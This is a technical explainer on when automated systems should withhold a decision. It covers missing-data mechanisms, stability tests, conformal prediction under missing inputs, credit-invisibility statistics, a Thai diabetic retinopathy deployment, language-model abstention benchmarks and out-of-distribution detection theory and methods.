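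- *Missing at random:* P(M = m | X) = P(M = m | the fields present). Self-employed applicants skip the income field more often than salaried ones, but among the self-employed, high and low earners skip it equally often.
- *Missing not at random:* the chance of a gap depends on the missing value itself, even among applicants who look the same in every other field.

The third kind can bias decisions in either direction. *Fair Conformal Prediction for Incomplete Covariate Data* (Kong, Liu and Yang, 2025) gives the example of wealthy people who prefer not to disclose their income in surveys. A lender that guesses their incomes from those of other applicants will guess too low and refuse good customers. If low earners leave the field blank instead, the lender will guess too high and approve loans it should refuse.

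The lender can test for the first kind. If 2% of salaried applicants and 9% of self-employed ones leave the field blank, and both groups are large enough to rule out chance, the gaps are not completely random. But no test on the same data can distinguish the second kind from the third. Suppose 1,000 applicants have the same job and match in every other field. 400 report an income below $40,000, 400 report a higher one and 200 report nothing. Both rows of this table fit what the lender sees.

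| Explanation | Reported, low | Reported, high | Blank, really low | Blank, really high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income has no effect on gaps | 400 | 400 | 100 | 100 |
| Only low earners leave gaps | 400 | 400 | 200 | 0 |

The rows differ only in the last two columns, which the lender cannot see, so the lender needs outside evidence, such as tax records for a random sample of the 200. Replies to letters asking for the income are weaker evidence, because the people who reply may differ from those who don't.

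### Required fields, counts and plausible values

The simplest trigger is a *required-field rule*, which suspends a decision whenever a listed field is blank. For example, Freddie Mac refuses to assess a file with no income amount. The rule is easy to explain and audit, but it also suspends decisions that the missing value would not have changed.

A second trigger suspends the decision when more than a set number of fields are blank. This treats all fields as equally important. Zaffran and colleagues point out that one missing value can create more uncertainty than many others if it matters most for the prediction.

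A better trigger is a *decision-stability test*, which checks whether the missing value could change the outcome:

1. Use past applicants who resemble this one in the fields present to estimate how likely each income is.
2. Draw many incomes at random from that estimate. Statisticians call this *multiple imputation*, and Rubin developed it too.
3. Run the model once with each income.
4. Suspend if more than a chosen share of the runs, such as 5%, give a different decision from the rest.

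Suppose a woman leaves her income blank, and we draw the ten incomes below from similar applicants. The second row shows the invented lender's estimate of repayment for each income, using the same formula as before.

| Income ($000) | 25 | 30 | 35 | 45 | 60 | 70 | 85 | 100 | 115 | 135 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

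The average income is $70,000. If the software fills the gap with that figure, the estimate is 0.82, above the confidence threshold of 0.80, and the system approves the loan. But filling in the average treats an unknown income as known, when three of the ten incomes would lead to a refusal. It also inflates the estimate, since the average of the ten estimates is 0.71. The curve flattens at high incomes, so the high earners raise the average by less than the low earners reduce it.

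If a wrong decision of either kind costs $200, the reasoning behind Chow's rule can also put a dollar value on learning the missing income. For the three low incomes, refusing is better than approving by $72, $49 and $25, which averages about $15 per file over all ten draws. A letter is therefore worth sending if it costs $10, but not if it costs $20.

Averaging the estimates would also have suspended this file, since 0.71 is below 0.80, but the stability test helps determine which fallback to use. Suppose a nurse leaves the income field blank, and the nurse's colleagues all report between $44,000 and $56,000. The estimates run from 0.55 to 0.69, so confidence is low, but every draw leads to approval. Asking for the income would not help, because no answer in that range would change the decision or raise the confidence to 0.80. The file should go straight to a loan officer.

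Ten draws are too few for a reliable test. If a quarter of the plausible incomes would reverse the decision, all ten draws would still agree 6% of the time. With 59 draws, full agreement would be about as rare even if only 5% of the incomes would reverse the decision. The extra draws add almost no time, since the model runs in a fraction of a second.

More draws cannot correct a biased source, however, and these draws come only from people who reported their incomes. If low earners tend to hide theirs, the test can give false reassurance. The lender can check how large this bias would have to be to change a decision. The nurse's approval could become a refusal if people who leave the field blank earn just 10% less than similar people who fill it in. For an applicant with plausible incomes of $90,000 to $120,000, people who leave it blank would have to earn less than half as much, so that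 approval, unlike the nurse's, is safe under almost any explanation of the missing income.

The three triggers treat these files differently. The count rule here suspends at two or more blanks, and the model uses only income.

| File | Required income field | Count of blanks | Stability test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income blank, plausibly $25,000 to $135,000 | Suspends | Decides | Suspends |
| Income blank, plausibly $90,000 to $120,000 | Suspends | Decides | Decides |
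| Phone number and previous address blank | Decides | Suspends | Decides |

The count rule gets the first and last files wrong because it doesn't depend on what the model uses. The required-field rule gets only the second file wrong, and is a reasonable choice when one field is essential and asking for it is easy.

Sadhukhan, Palit and Sengupta (2022), in *Reconnoitering the class distinguishing abilities of the features, to know them better*, proposed a related test for problems with several possible answers. They illustrated it using handwritten digits with one quarter of the image hidden. Without the top right quarter, a 7 looks much like a 1, so a system choosing between those two should refuse to answer. Without the bottom left quarter, it can still tell a 7 from a 1 but may confuse a 5 with a 6.

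Their method trains one model on all the features and one more for each feature, with that feature left out. For each pair of answers, such as 1 and 7, it then calculates how well each model separates them. If T is the number of cases from the pair that the model gets right and F is the number that it mistakes for each other, their score simplifies to

2T / (2T + F).

Suppose the full model gets 190 of 200 cases right and confuses the other 10, for a score of 0.97. If the score falls to 0.79 without the top right quarter, that quarter is important for telling 1 from 7, and the system withholds its answer when the quarter is missing and 1 and 7 are the likely answers. On five real datasets, Sadhukhan and colleagues found that the model was much more accurate on the cases it decided than it would have been on those it withheld. The scores are quick to look up once the models are trained, but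 they apply to a pair of answers in general, whereas the stability test uses the details of the individual case. They also cover only one missing feature at a time. Twenty features can be missing in over a million combinations, too many to train a model for each.

### A control chart for the missing rate

A control chart of the daily missing rate can detect a fault that affects many files at once, such as a broken web form. If a share p̄ of cases normally lack the field and n cases arrive each day, the upper limit is

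p̄ + 3 √( p̄(1 − p̄) / n ).

For a lender with a 2% baseline and 400 applications a day, the standard deviation is √(0.02 × 0.98 / 400) = 0.7%, so the limit is 2% + 3 × 0.7% = 4.1%. The lender would normally see about eight blanks a day, and 17 or more would trigger a signal.

False alarms are somewhat more common than the three-sigma rule suggests, because counts of rare events have a longer upper tail than the normal curve. On stable data, the chance of 17 or more blanks is 0.34%, so a false alarm occurs about once every 300 days. A broken form that raises the rate to 30% would trigger a signal on the first day. On average, the chart would take just over two days to detect a rise to 4% and about ten days to detect a rise to 3%. A CUSUM of the daily counts would work better for such small changes.

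The lower limit comes out slightly below zero, so a low missing rate can never cause a signal. The chart would therefore not detect a software update that starts entering zero for missing incomes. The missing rate would fall to zero while the model refused people based on invented figures. By chance alone, a day with no blanks would occur only about once in nine years, so the lender should treat such a day as a signal too.

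A signal does not identify the cause. The rate can also rise because more self-employed people are applying, which requires no repair. Separate charts for salaried and self-employed applicants would help distinguish a change in the applicants from a fault in the form. But each chart would have fewer cases, so its limits would be wider and small changes would take longer to detect.

### Why conformal intervals fail for some patterns of gaps

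Conformal prediction can produce an interval for a number as well as a list of possible answers. Suppose a lender predicts how much an applicant can afford to repay each month and requires at least $300. The lender can approve her if the 90% interval runs from $340 to $420, but should suspend the decision if the interval runs from $250 to $510. If missing data make the prediction less certain but the interval does not widen to match, the lender will decide cases that it should suspend.

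The ordinary approach is to fill in the missing values, predict the outcomes of past cases, and make the prediction intervals wide enough that 90% of them contain the true outcome. Zaffran and colleagues prove that intervals set this way will, on average, contain the true outcome for at least 90% of new cases, whatever the reason for the gaps. The proof requires the new cases to be exchangeable with the old ones and the filling-in method to treat them all alike.

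The average can conceal large differences between patterns of missing fields. Zaffran and colleagues' smallest simulation has three inputs with weights of 1, 2 and −1, which could stand for savings, income and debts:

outcome = savings + 2 × income − debts + noise.

Each input and the noise have a variance of 1, and each pair of inputs has a correlation of 0.8. The shortest interval that gives 90% coverage has a length of

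2 × 1.645 × √(v + 1),

where v is the variance that the missing inputs add after the model has used the others to estimate them. When only income is missing, savings and debts predict it with a remaining variance of 0.29. Its weight of 2 multiplies this by four, so v is 1.16 and the interval needs a length of 4.8. With nothing missing, v is zero and the length is 3.3.

Suppose each input is missing 20% of the time, completely at random, and the system uses the same interval length for everybody. A length of 3.8 gives 90% coverage on average, but the calculated coverage depends on which inputs are missing.

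| Missing | Length needed for 90% coverage | Coverage with a length of 3.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.3 | 94% |
| Savings | 3.7 | 91% |
| Savings and debts | 3.9 | 89% |
| Income | 4.8 | 81% |
| Savings and income | 6.1 | 70% |

A missing income does more harm than missing savings and debts together, which is another reason not to rely on the number of missing inputs. Prediction intervals that can vary in length do not necessarily solve the problem. In a simulation with ten inputs, Zaffran and colleagues gave the model a record of which inputs were missing, but its intervals hardly widened as more inputs went missing.

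### Masking the calibration data

Their repair is to calibrate each prediction on past cases with the same gaps. If a new applicant has left out her income, the system hides the incomes of past applicants, fills them in as if they had been missing, and measures how far its predictions are from the known outcomes. Those errors then set the width of her interval. Zaffran and colleagues developed two versions:

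- *Exact masking* uses only past cases whose gaps are all among the new applicant's gaps, so that hiding the rest produces an identical pattern. This gives accurate intervals but discards many cases.
- *Nested masking* keeps every past case, including those with additional gaps, and temporarily hides the same additional fields for the new applicant when comparing her with each one. This wastes no data, but the intervals are usually wider than necessary.

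Exact masking leaves fewer usable past cases as the number of fields grows. Suppose there are ten fields, each independently missing 20% of the time, and a new applicant's record lacks only her income. A past case is usable if the other nine fields are all present, and about 13% of cases meet that condition. With 100 fields, almost none would.

Zaffran and colleagues tested the methods on French hospital records of 28,855 trauma patients. They predicted each patient's platelet level on arrival, which helps doctors anticipate the need for a transfusion, from seven inputs with up to 24% of values missing. The ordinary intervals contained the true level for more than 90% of patients overall, but for less than 90% of those with *complete* data. Masking corrected this and shortened the intervals on average. The comparison left out seven patterns of missing data with 200 patients or fewer, and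 rare patterns are the hardest to calibrate.

The guarantee for each pattern also requires the gaps to be completely random. Fan, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Mask-Conditional Conformal Prediction*, removed this restriction with a method that they first released in December 2025. It fills in the past cases with random plausible values, then hides the fields that the new applicant lacks. Finally, it gives each past case a weight:

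weight = frequency among real cases with this pattern of gaps / frequency among the filled-in cases.

The frequencies are for each combination of visible fields and outcome. If applicants who leave their income blank default twice as often as otherwise similar applicants in the filled-in data, the defaults in the filled-in data count double. To estimate the weights, Fan and colleagues train a second model to tell the two groups apart. If the groups are the same size and the model gives a case a 60% chance of being real, the case's weight is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5.

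With correct weights, the guarantee covers all three of Rubin's kinds of missing data. It holds even though no one can tell the second kind from the third, because the method requires only the outcomes of people who left the income field blank, not their incomes. A lender that has always refused such people has no outcomes for them, so it cannot estimate the weights.

Fan and colleagues' simulation had ten inputs, each missing half the time, and 1,023 patterns of gaps. Filling in the gaps without masking gave 90.6% coverage overall but only 61.8% for the worst pattern. The new method reached the 90% target for each pattern, with intervals about 30% shorter than those from nested masking. Most of the improvement in coverage came from masking, since leaving out the weights reduced the worst coverage only to about 89%. But the gaps in that test were completely random, so the weights had little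 to correct. With 100 inputs, one version of the method achieved 91% coverage and the other only 88%.

*Beyond Imputation* (Fan, Vo and colleagues, November 2026) presents another method, which leaves the gaps unfilled. It uses a model made of many decision trees, which can send a blank value down its own branch. The method takes the output of every tree, adds a marker for each missing field, and learns from past cases how wide the interval should be for each combination. One version guarantees at least 90% coverage among all cases that lack a given field, such as income, whatever the reason for the gap. Another gives the same guarantee for each full pattern of missing fields that appears in the calibration data, but only an approximate one for other patterns.

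*Beyond Imputation* includes a test of predicting how long patients would stay in intensive care, using 300 inputs and 50 patterns of missing values. Coverage fell short of the target by an average of less than half a percentage point per pattern. When the researchers replaced the trees with filled-in values plus the same markers, the average shortfall was about five points, and 27 of the 50 patterns had less than 90% coverage. The new method failed mostly on patterns that appeared, on average, fewer than twice among the 1,000 calibration cases. A system could count how often each pattern has occurred and suspend decisions for the rarest ones.

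### Unscored credit files in the United States

US credit scoring uses a version of the required-field rule. If a person's credit record has too little information, or nothing recent, the scoring model returns no score. Kambara and Luce (2025), in *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate*, calculated how many adults this affected in December 2020.

| Status | Share of US adults |
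|---|---|
| Scored | 87.5% |
| Unscored, record too old | 5.9% |
| Unscored, too little information | 3.9% |
| No credit record | 2.7% |

The two unscored groups make up 9.8% of adults, or about 25 million people, and another 7 million have no record. These figures come from one commercial scoring model, and other models might score some of these people. When an applicant has no score, some lenders may assess the application by hand and others may refuse it, so a missing score can lead to either a suspension of the automated decision or a rejection.

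The gaps are unlikely to be completely random. Kambara and Luce cite a survey by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures US bank deposits, that found households without a bank account were much less likely to have a credit card or personal loan. Having no history of borrowing does not show that someone would fail to repay.

The bureau had to correct its original estimate because the dataset left out records that contained only deferred student loans, debts in collection or closed accounts. The researchers counted people with such records as having none, and in 2015 the bureau reported that 11.0% of adults had no credit record in 2010. The corrected figure is 5.8%, and the share with an unscored record rises from 8.3% to 12.7%. This matters for the choice of fallback because a lender can look up an old or thin record and ask about it, but has nothing to look up for a person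 without one.

### Rejected eye photographs in Thailand

A photograph can lack the information needed for a decision. In Thailand, nurses photograph the eyes of diabetes patients to check for retinopathy, a disease of the retina that can cause blindness. The country has about 4.5 million of these patients and 200 retinal specialists, and results can take ten weeks. In 11 clinics, Google tested a system that could, in principle, give a result in ten minutes. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed the nurses who used it.

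The system was over 90% accurate in the laboratory, and its designers protected that accuracy by making it reject poor-quality photographs. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), it rejected more than a fifth of the images. Nurses were scanning dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and sometimes lost time trying to retake or edit a rejected image. The share of patients affected may have been larger than the share of images, because with one photograph of each eye, a 20% rejection rate would affect between 20% and 40% of patients, depending on how often both photographs failed.

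Patients with a rejected image had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Nurses found this frustrating when they could see no sign of disease in the photograph. The fallback also sent more patients to specialists, even though the system was being used because there were too few of them.

Ignoring the rejected images would not have been safe either. Bad lighting is unrelated to the state of a patient's retina, but a cataract can also blur a photograph, and people with diabetes are more likely to have cataracts. A rejected image can therefore be a sign of eye disease, which would make it missing not at random.

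Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020) describes a less burdensome fallback. Under the study's revised procedure, eye specialists reviewed the rejected images alongside the patients' medical records, so patients were no longer all referred automatically and had to see a specialist only if the reviewer thought it necessary. Better lighting or a camera that warned the nurse immediately would have prevented some of the suspensions.

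A larger study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (2022), covered 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The system was 94.7% accurate at detecting sight-threatening retinopathy, and specialists checked every image as a precaution. Of the patients, 2,412 (31.5%) received a referral. That figure includes patients with signs of disease or poor eyesight as well as those whose images were unusable, so it does not show how many referrals were due to the quality threshold alone.

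### Questions that leave out a necessary fact

Missing information is harder to detect in ordinary language because there is no blank field to count. If someone asks what Ana paid for her apples at $2 each, the number of apples is missing, but the question is still a complete sentence. A language model has to determine which facts the answer requires before it can detect the gap.

AbstentionBench, a set of tests that Polina Kirichenko and colleagues at Meta released in 2025, measures whether language models decline to answer such questions. Its 20 datasets also include questions with false premises and questions that nobody can answer. Some are mathematics and science problems from which the researchers removed necessary information. Among the 20 models tested, larger ones were hardly better at abstaining. Additional training in step-by-step reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average,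 even in mathematics and science, where that training usually improves accuracy. Careful instructions helped but did not solve the problem. These results are for models available by mid-2025, and later ones may behave differently.

A likely explanation is that this training mostly rewards correct final answers to problems that have one, so a model gets little practice at recognizing problems that don't. The same habit can lead a software agent to invent a missing parameter and act on it. The stability test is a partial remedy. Three apples would cost $6 and five would cost $10, so the answer depends on the missing number of apples, and the model should ask for it.

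## Suspending when an input is unlike the training data (from 1993)

A loan file can be complete and consistent and still describe a kind of borrower absent from the training data. Chow's rule can't detect this, because it only compares the known answers with one another. In 1993 two French researchers, Dubuisson and Masson, added a second test, which suspends the decision when the input is too rare. They called this *distance rejection*, as opposed to the *ambiguity rejection* of Chow's rule. *A family of measures for best top-n class-selective decision rules* (Le Capitaine and Frélicot, 2012) credits them with the first rule of this kind, although Hendrickx and colleagues cite work on the general idea from 1985.

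### Why confidence can be highest far from the data

Take a system that sorts cases into classes A and B using one measurement, x. In the training data the two classes are equally common. A's values centre on −1 and B's on +1, and both follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1. Bayes' theorem then gives

P(B | x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2x)).

Dubuisson and Masson's rule uses the *mixture density*, which measures how common a value is across all classes together:

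f(x) = P(A) f(x | A) + P(B) f(x | B).

The system suspends the decision when f(x) is below a threshold. Here are four cases under both rules.

| x | Probability of B | Density f(x) | Chow's rule (threshold 0.80) | Distance rejection (threshold 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 | Suspends | Decides |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.23 | Decides | Decides |
| 4 | 0.9997 | 0.002 | Decides | Suspends |
| 10 | above 0.99999999 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ | Decides | Suspends |

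A value of 10 is extremely unlikely in either class, but it is about 485 million times more likely in B than in A, and the confidence depends only on that ratio. The density threshold suspends the decision for this value, but it also suspends about 0.7% of ordinary cases.

Boatas, Dubuisson and Dillies-Peltier (1999) applied both rules to a real problem in *On-board diagnosis of car catalytic converters using statistical pattern recognition*. They had readings from a new converter and from one so worn that it had reached the emission limit, but none from converters in between, which would have been expensive to produce. They estimated the density with *Parzen windows*, a method that places a small bump at every training reading and adds them up. The system named a class only if its probability was above 0.7 and the density was at least 0.02.

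Plain distance rejection could not distinguish a half-worn converter, which was still legal, from one in worse condition than the worn example. So Boatas and colleagues marked out two regions by hand, one between the known classes and one beyond the worn converter, and gave each its own label. This works when engineers know roughly where the missing cases will fall. The team had not yet measured the false alarm rate.

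Researchers soon applied the idea to neural networks. *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (Bishop, 1994) studied how the reliability of a network's output depends on how novel its input is. *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection* (Roberts and Tarassenko, 1994) modelled normal data as a mixture of bell curves, adding curves as needed, and used this model to detect epileptic seizures in a medical recording.

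Density estimates need far more data as the number of measurements grows. If each measurement is divided into ten bands, two measurements give 100 combinations and ten give 10 billion, most of which will contain no training data. *One-class* methods from the late 1990s avoid part of this problem by estimating only a boundary around the training data. Tax and Duin's method finds the smallest sphere that holds most of the training data and treats anything outside it as unfamiliar.

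### Six learned detectors

Raw pixels work poorly for either approach, so most modern detectors use numbers from inside a trained classifier. The second-to-last layer of an image network turns a photograph into a list of *features*, z, often hundreds or thousands of numbers long. The last layer converts these into one raw score, or *logit*, f_k, for each class k.

The simplest detector takes the *highest softmax probability*:

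score = max over k of e^(f_k) / Σⱼ e^(fⱼ).

The ordinary confidence score needs only the network's outputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it as a baseline for detecting unfamiliar inputs in 2016. In practice, computers round very high probabilities to exactly 1, which loses the order of the most confident cases. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, tested one network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. The score's AUROC for finding wrong answers rose from 0.86 to 0.95 when they calculated the probabilities with 64-bit numbers instead of the usual 32-bit ones.

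The *energy score* keeps information that softmax discards:

score = log Σ_k e^(f_k).

Suppose one photograph has logits of 8, 2 and 1, and another has 4, −2 and −3. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so both photographs get a confidence of 0.997. Their energy scores are 8.0 and 4.0. The second photograph is the more suspicious one, because its evidence for every class is weaker. (Many papers reverse the sign, so that high energy means unfamiliar.)

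A third detector measures the *distance to the nearest class centre* in feature space:

score = min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c).

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the T² chart, with features in place of the weight and height of coffee bags. It needs labelled training data to estimate each class's centre μ_c and the shared covariance matrix Σ, and it assumes that every class forms an oval cloud of the same shape.

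*Nearest-neighbour* detectors drop that assumption. If z₍ₖ₎ is the k-th closest training example to z, then

score = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖.

The system has to store the features of its training examples and search them for every new case. *Optimum Reject Options for Prototype-based Classification* (2015) describes a version that uses only the smallest distance (k = 1). A larger k is safer, because with k = 1 a single outlier in the training data makes any new case near it look familiar.

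A *generative model* learns how common inputs are, so it can supply a likelihood directly:

score = log p(x).

It needs no labels, but it does need a second model, which can be expensive to train.

Finally, *outlier exposure* changes the classifier itself. During training, engineers show it familiar cases with their labels and a sample of outliers for which the target is an equal probability for each of the K classes. The network minimises

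average of −log p_y(x) over familiar cases + α × average of −(1/K) Σ_k log p_k(x′) over outliers,

where y is the right label and α sets the weight of the outliers. The system can then use the highest softmax probability as before. The method depends on having outliers that resemble the ones that will turn up later.

Engineers can set the threshold for any of these scores without a single unfamiliar example:

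1. Set aside familiar cases that the network did not train on, say 1,000.
2. Score them and sort them from the most unfamiliar to the least.
3. Choose the share of familiar cases that it is acceptable to suspend, say 5%, and put the threshold at the 50th case.

The system will then suspend about 5% of future familiar cases, provided they come from the same source, by the same counting argument as in conformal prediction. The false alarm rate is slightly lower, because the system would have got some of those cases wrong. The procedure doesn't measure how many unfamiliar cases the system will accept. Researchers measure this on test sets and usually call it "FPR95". *Miss rate* is a clearer name, because it is the share of unfamiliar cases that the system accepts when the threshold keeps 95% of familiar ones.

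### Generative models that prefer unfamiliar images

In 2018, Nalisnick and colleagues found that generative models, which seem the most principled of these detectors, could give higher likelihoods to images unlike their training data than to images like it. Models trained on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10 gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to new CIFAR-10 images.

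Part of the reason is that an input can have a very high likelihood and still be very untypical. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose a crude model treats each number as an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The log-likelihood is then a constant minus half the sum of the squared numbers. That sum is about 3,072, give or take 78, for images drawn from the model, and zero for a plain grey image with every number at the average. The grey image therefore has a log-likelihood about 1,536 higher than a typical image, although the model would practically never produce it. Images with half the usual variance would have a log-likelihood about 768 higher. Nalisnick and colleagues traced the house-number result to a similar cause, because those images have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 but vary less.

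A two-sided threshold, which suspends the decision when the likelihood is either too high or too low, would catch the grey image. It would still miss unfamiliar images that happen to have the usual total variance.

There is a deeper problem, which a perfect generative model would not solve. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, a study from New York University and Capital One (and not by the group that tested JEV), point out that deciding where a case came from requires the ratio

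p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | familiar).

A generative model of familiar data supplies only the denominator of the likelihood ratio of unfamiliar to familiar data. In the paper's simplest example, familiar values follow a normal curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar values follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. An accurate model of the familiar data gives −2 and +2 the same suspicion score, although −2 is almost certainly familiar, and its AUROC is 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, ranks higher values as more suspicious and reaches 0.92, the best possible AUROC for this example.

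The same thing happened with real images. Li and colleagues modeled features of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and found that detection steadily improved as they deliberately made the model less accurate. Among models trained on celebrity faces, those with better likelihoods were not consistently better at detecting CIFAR-10 images.

### New classes, changed conditions, and near and far cases

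An input can be unfamiliar because the right answer is not one the system can give. If a network that labels every image as a cat or a dog is given a picture of an airplane, both possible answers are wrong, so suspending the decision is always justified. Researchers call this a *semantic shift*. In a *covariate shift*, the system can still give the right answer but the conditions have changed, as when a hospital buys a new scanner. The system may still be right, in which case a suspension is a false alarm.

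Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) show in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* how hard it is to say at what point conditions count as changed. They brightened CIFAR-10 test images step by step and recorded the network's accuracy.

| Brightness factor | 1 (original) | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94% | 80% | 55% | 38% |

At a factor of 2 the images are plainly different from the training data, but suspending all of them would reject four right answers for every wrong one. Detecting unfamiliar images also conflicts with another design aim. Engineers design image networks to ignore changes such as an object's position, and the better they succeed, the less such changes affect the features that a detector uses.

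New classes range from *near* to *far*. Jaeger and colleagues give the example of a classifier that distinguishes apes from bears, for which a meerkat is a near case and a photograph of a house number is a far one. Most studies use the OpenOOD benchmark, which *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes. When CIFAR-10 is the familiar set, the near cases come from CIFAR-100 and another collection of everyday objects, and the far cases include handwritten digits and surface textures. ImageNet's classes are too varied for a clean division by meaning, so the benchmark's designers sorted the unfamiliar sets by how hard they were to detect. Detectors therefore do worse on ImageNet's near cases because of how the sets were sorted.

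*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) suggests that testers with only one dataset can leave some classes out of training and use them as the unfamiliar cases. These cases usually resemble the training data, since all the classes come from the same collection.

### Li and colleagues on what detectors measure

Li and colleagues argue that near cases expose a flaw in the whole approach. Feature-based detectors measure how far a case lies from the training examples, and logit-based detectors measure doubt about which known label fits. Neither measures the probability that the case came from outside the training distribution, and more data or a better formula won't change that.

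Their clearest demonstration uses a network trained on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks), which it classified with 95% accuracy. They then tested it on images of dogs. A network can tell cats from trucks by fur, ears and legs, which dogs also have, and its training did not reward it for learning what separates cats from dogs. The dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats', and using distance to the nearest class centre to detect the dogs gave an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

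The importer's loan application can fail in the same way. Any distance detector will flag it if she enters her firm's turnover of $400,000 as income, but not if she enters her true income of $60,000, because income is the model's only input and her file is then identical to that of a salaried applicant with the same income. A rule that checks the type of income would flag her application, but only if somebody at the lender had thought of business owners in advance.

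Li and colleagues ran an *oracle experiment* to find out how much of the problem comes from the features themselves. For each combination of four networks trained on ImageNet and three sets of unfamiliar images, they trained a simple linear classifier to separate familiar from unfamiliar images using the network's features. They gave the classifier labels showing which images were unfamiliar, which no real detector has. On the harder sets, even this classifier could not fully separate the two groups.

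They call the remaining error irreducible for any method based on those features. This claim is too strong because the oracle was linear, and a more flexible classifier, or one with access to earlier layers, might make fewer errors. Still, the oracle gives a generous estimate of what a real detector could achieve, because it used labels that a real detector would not have.

Irrelevant features also make unfamiliar images harder to detect. Li and colleagues used the unfamiliar images to choose the combinations of features that best distinguished them. Measuring distance with only those features raised AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average. The best combinations for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others, so an engineer can't choose them without knowing what kind of unfamiliar images to expect. Even with the largest network they tested, which was trained on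 images from across the internet, the oracle still had more than 5% error on a difficult set.

Detectors based on logits fail in two ways. They can mistake a familiar image for an unfamiliar one when it is ambiguous, such as a photograph with objects from several classes, because the network rightly has low confidence in any one label. When the detectors had to separate only such images from unfamiliar ones, their AUROC was about 0.6. They can also miss unfamiliar images that the network labels with high confidence. Across 14 networks trained on ImageNet, the average miss rate of the logit-based detectors was above 60%.

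They report similar failures in text. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another was 96% accurate on its own test set, but detectors missed over 90% of the examples from two other datasets. One of these, SNLI, has the same task and the same three possible answers, so the model may well have classified many of its examples correctly. Missing an SNLI example is a failure only if the detector is meant to identify where the example came from.

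The usual remedies did not remove the problem:

- *Outlier exposure* improved detection of most new classes, but not of handwritten digits, and cut accuracy under changed conditions by more than ten percentage points. The network had learned to be unsure about images that it could otherwise have classified.
- *An "anything else" class* worked only for outliers like those in training. A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else", recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar but not hamsters and mice.
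- *Disagreement among plausible versions of a model* shrinks as familiar data accumulate, because the data leave fewer versions plausible. In their test, detection became worse as the training set grew, although the unfamiliar cases had not become any more familiar.
- *Adding a feature score to a logit score* helped on some datasets and networks but not consistently.

### When detection is learnable

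In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) asked whether any algorithm could learn to detect unfamiliar inputs when given only familiar data. Roughly, they call detection *learnable* over a set of possible situations if, with enough data, a single algorithm's expected error comes as close as we like to the lowest achievable error in every situation in the set.

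They prove that this is impossible when the set includes every situation, because familiar and unfamiliar cases may overlap. Suppose, for example, that half of all new cases are unfamiliar, and familiar cases have scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. In situation A, every unfamiliar case scores above 80. The best rule suspends everything above 80, which needlessly suspends a fifth of the familiar cases, for a total error of 10%. In situation B, every unfamiliar case scores below 20, and the best rule suspends everything below 20, with the same error. The training data contain only familiar cases and are the same in both situations, so the algorithm cannot determine which rule to use, however much data it has. Suspending cases in both ranges gives an error of 20% in either situation, and no other rule guarantees less.

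Fang and colleagues also prove that detection cannot be learned under some conditions where familiar and unfamiliar cases never overlap. They identify conditions under which it can be learned, and conclude that no single detector will work everywhere. Their theory does support detecting cases far from the training data, such as images that differ from the familiar ones in both subject and style.

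Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, obtained more positive results by relaxing the definition of learnability. *Uniform* learnability requires a number of examples, fixed in advance, that is enough for every situation in the set. *Non-uniform* learnability only requires the algorithm to eventually stop with a good detector, however many examples that takes. Separation without overlap is still not enough under the looser definition, which disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues, but it can be enough with additional assumptions.

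| Assumption | Non-uniformly learnable | Uniformly learnable |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | No | No |
| A gap wider than a known distance τ | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| No overlap, and familiar or unfamiliar cases have a density that changes smoothly | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| No overlap, and a familiar region without dents or holes | No, with two or more measurements | No |
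| The same, with familiar cases that have a continuous distribution | Yes | No |

For the second row, the algorithm amounts to a nearest-neighbour detector, which accepts a new case only if some training example lies within τ of it. Because of the gap, it never accepts an unfamiliar case. It suspends familiar cases from regions where it has no examples yet, but their share falls towards zero as data accumulate.

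This guarantee has limited practical use. With many measurements, filling the familiar region takes an enormous number of examples, for the same reason that density estimation does. Nobody can verify τ from familiar data alone. The gap between cats and dogs can also disappear in the features of a network that wasn't trained to tell them apart, as happened in the dog experiment. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors do better in practice than the worst-case theory allows because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties.

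### The best current results

*Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports some of the lowest recent miss rates for a classifier trained on ImageNet, with thresholds that accept 95% of familiar images. Its new score measures how much an image would add to the diversity of the features of familiar images.

| Unfamiliar images | Highest softmax probability | Nearest neighbours | Vendi score |
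|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-Hard (near) | 81% | 87% | 70% |
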